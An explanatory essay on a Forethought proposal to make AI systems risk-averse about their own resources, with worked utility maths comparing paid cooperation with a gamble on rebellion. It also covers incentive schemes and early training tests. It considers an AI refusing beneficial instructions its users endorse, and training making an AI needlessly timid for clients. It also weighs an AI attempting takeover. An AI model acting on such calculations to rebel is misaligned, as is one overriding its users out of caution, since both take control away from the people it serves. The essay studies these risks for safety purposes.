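where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α is how averse it is to risk. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, because the AI treats the same gamble in the same way however rich it is. Paté-Cornell measures attitudes to risk by −U″/U′, which for this function is always α.

Suppose that α is 0.01 and that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing. Success is worth almost 1, however much the AI gains, so a 50% chance of it is worth 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if spread out as a wage.

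Few people would share the AI's preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of owning the universe, and Forethought doesn't claim that the AI's preferences are wise. Repeating a gamble also affects these preferences very differently from the attitudes Thoma describes. With α at 0.01, the AI values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it takes a certain $40 instead. It values 100 such independent gambles at 100 times as much, about $3,800, so it would rather have a certain $4,000. Yet the gambles pay $5,000 on average, with less than a 2% chance of paying less than $4,000.

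This stubbornness helps with safety, because the AI can't reason its way into a rebellion by imagining many copies of itself taking the same gamble. But it would be a serious fault in an AI that made thousands of decisions for other people.

### How a cautious AI could still be useful

Forethought replies that an AI can be cautious with its own resources and have any attitude to risk with its user's, provided that its pay gives it the right incentives. Hedge funds similarly pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's money.

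One simple scheme would pay the AI a fixed bonus with a probability that depends on the client's result. Suppose the client can have a certain $40 or a 50% chance of $100, and each dollar she receives raises the AI's chance of the bonus by one percentage point. The certain $40 gives the AI a 40% chance, and the gamble gives it a 50% chance overall. The AI therefore prefers the gamble, as a risk-neutral client would, however cautious it is about money.

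The scheme can also match a cautious client's attitude to risk. If the AI's chance of the bonus is the square root of her share of the $100, the certain $40 gives it a 63% chance and the gamble still gives it 50%, so it chooses the $40 for her. Forethought's proposal therefore doesn't have to conflict with deference to users, but somebody still has to decide which client attitude to reward.

The separation is less reliable if the AI cares about the results. Forethought considers an AI that values only human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but carried a tiny extra risk of a terrible future, even if everyone it served thought the risk worth taking. Forethought therefore advises against combining such risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions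 would instead regard serious disobedience as the catastrophe to avoid.

Training could also blur the distinction between the AI's own attitude to risk and its user's. Forethought warns that an AI rewarded for cautious choices might become timid or unambitious in general. It could then recommend investments that are too safe for its user, even though its developers wanted it to be cautious only about its own gains. Developers could check for this by offering the AI the same gamble twice, once for itself and once for a client who has said how much risk she wants to take.

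### What developers ask for, and what tests have found

Forethought loosely describes the aim of current AI companies as "constrained instruction-following", citing documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It suggests that companies add risk aversion in resources to their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AIs should behave. Following instructions doesn't by itself determine how much risk to take for a user. If Ana tells an AI to book a flight with a connection, she hasn't said what chance of missing the connection she would accept.

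There is some early evidence that training can change how language models choose between gambles. Forethought reports that in its first experiments, models trained to be risk-averse at low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse at astronomically high ones. It also proposes training models on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Researchers can actually pay out the smaller prizes, but they can't safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world. A model's choices in imaginary gambles, like a person's, may be a poor guide to its choices in real ones.
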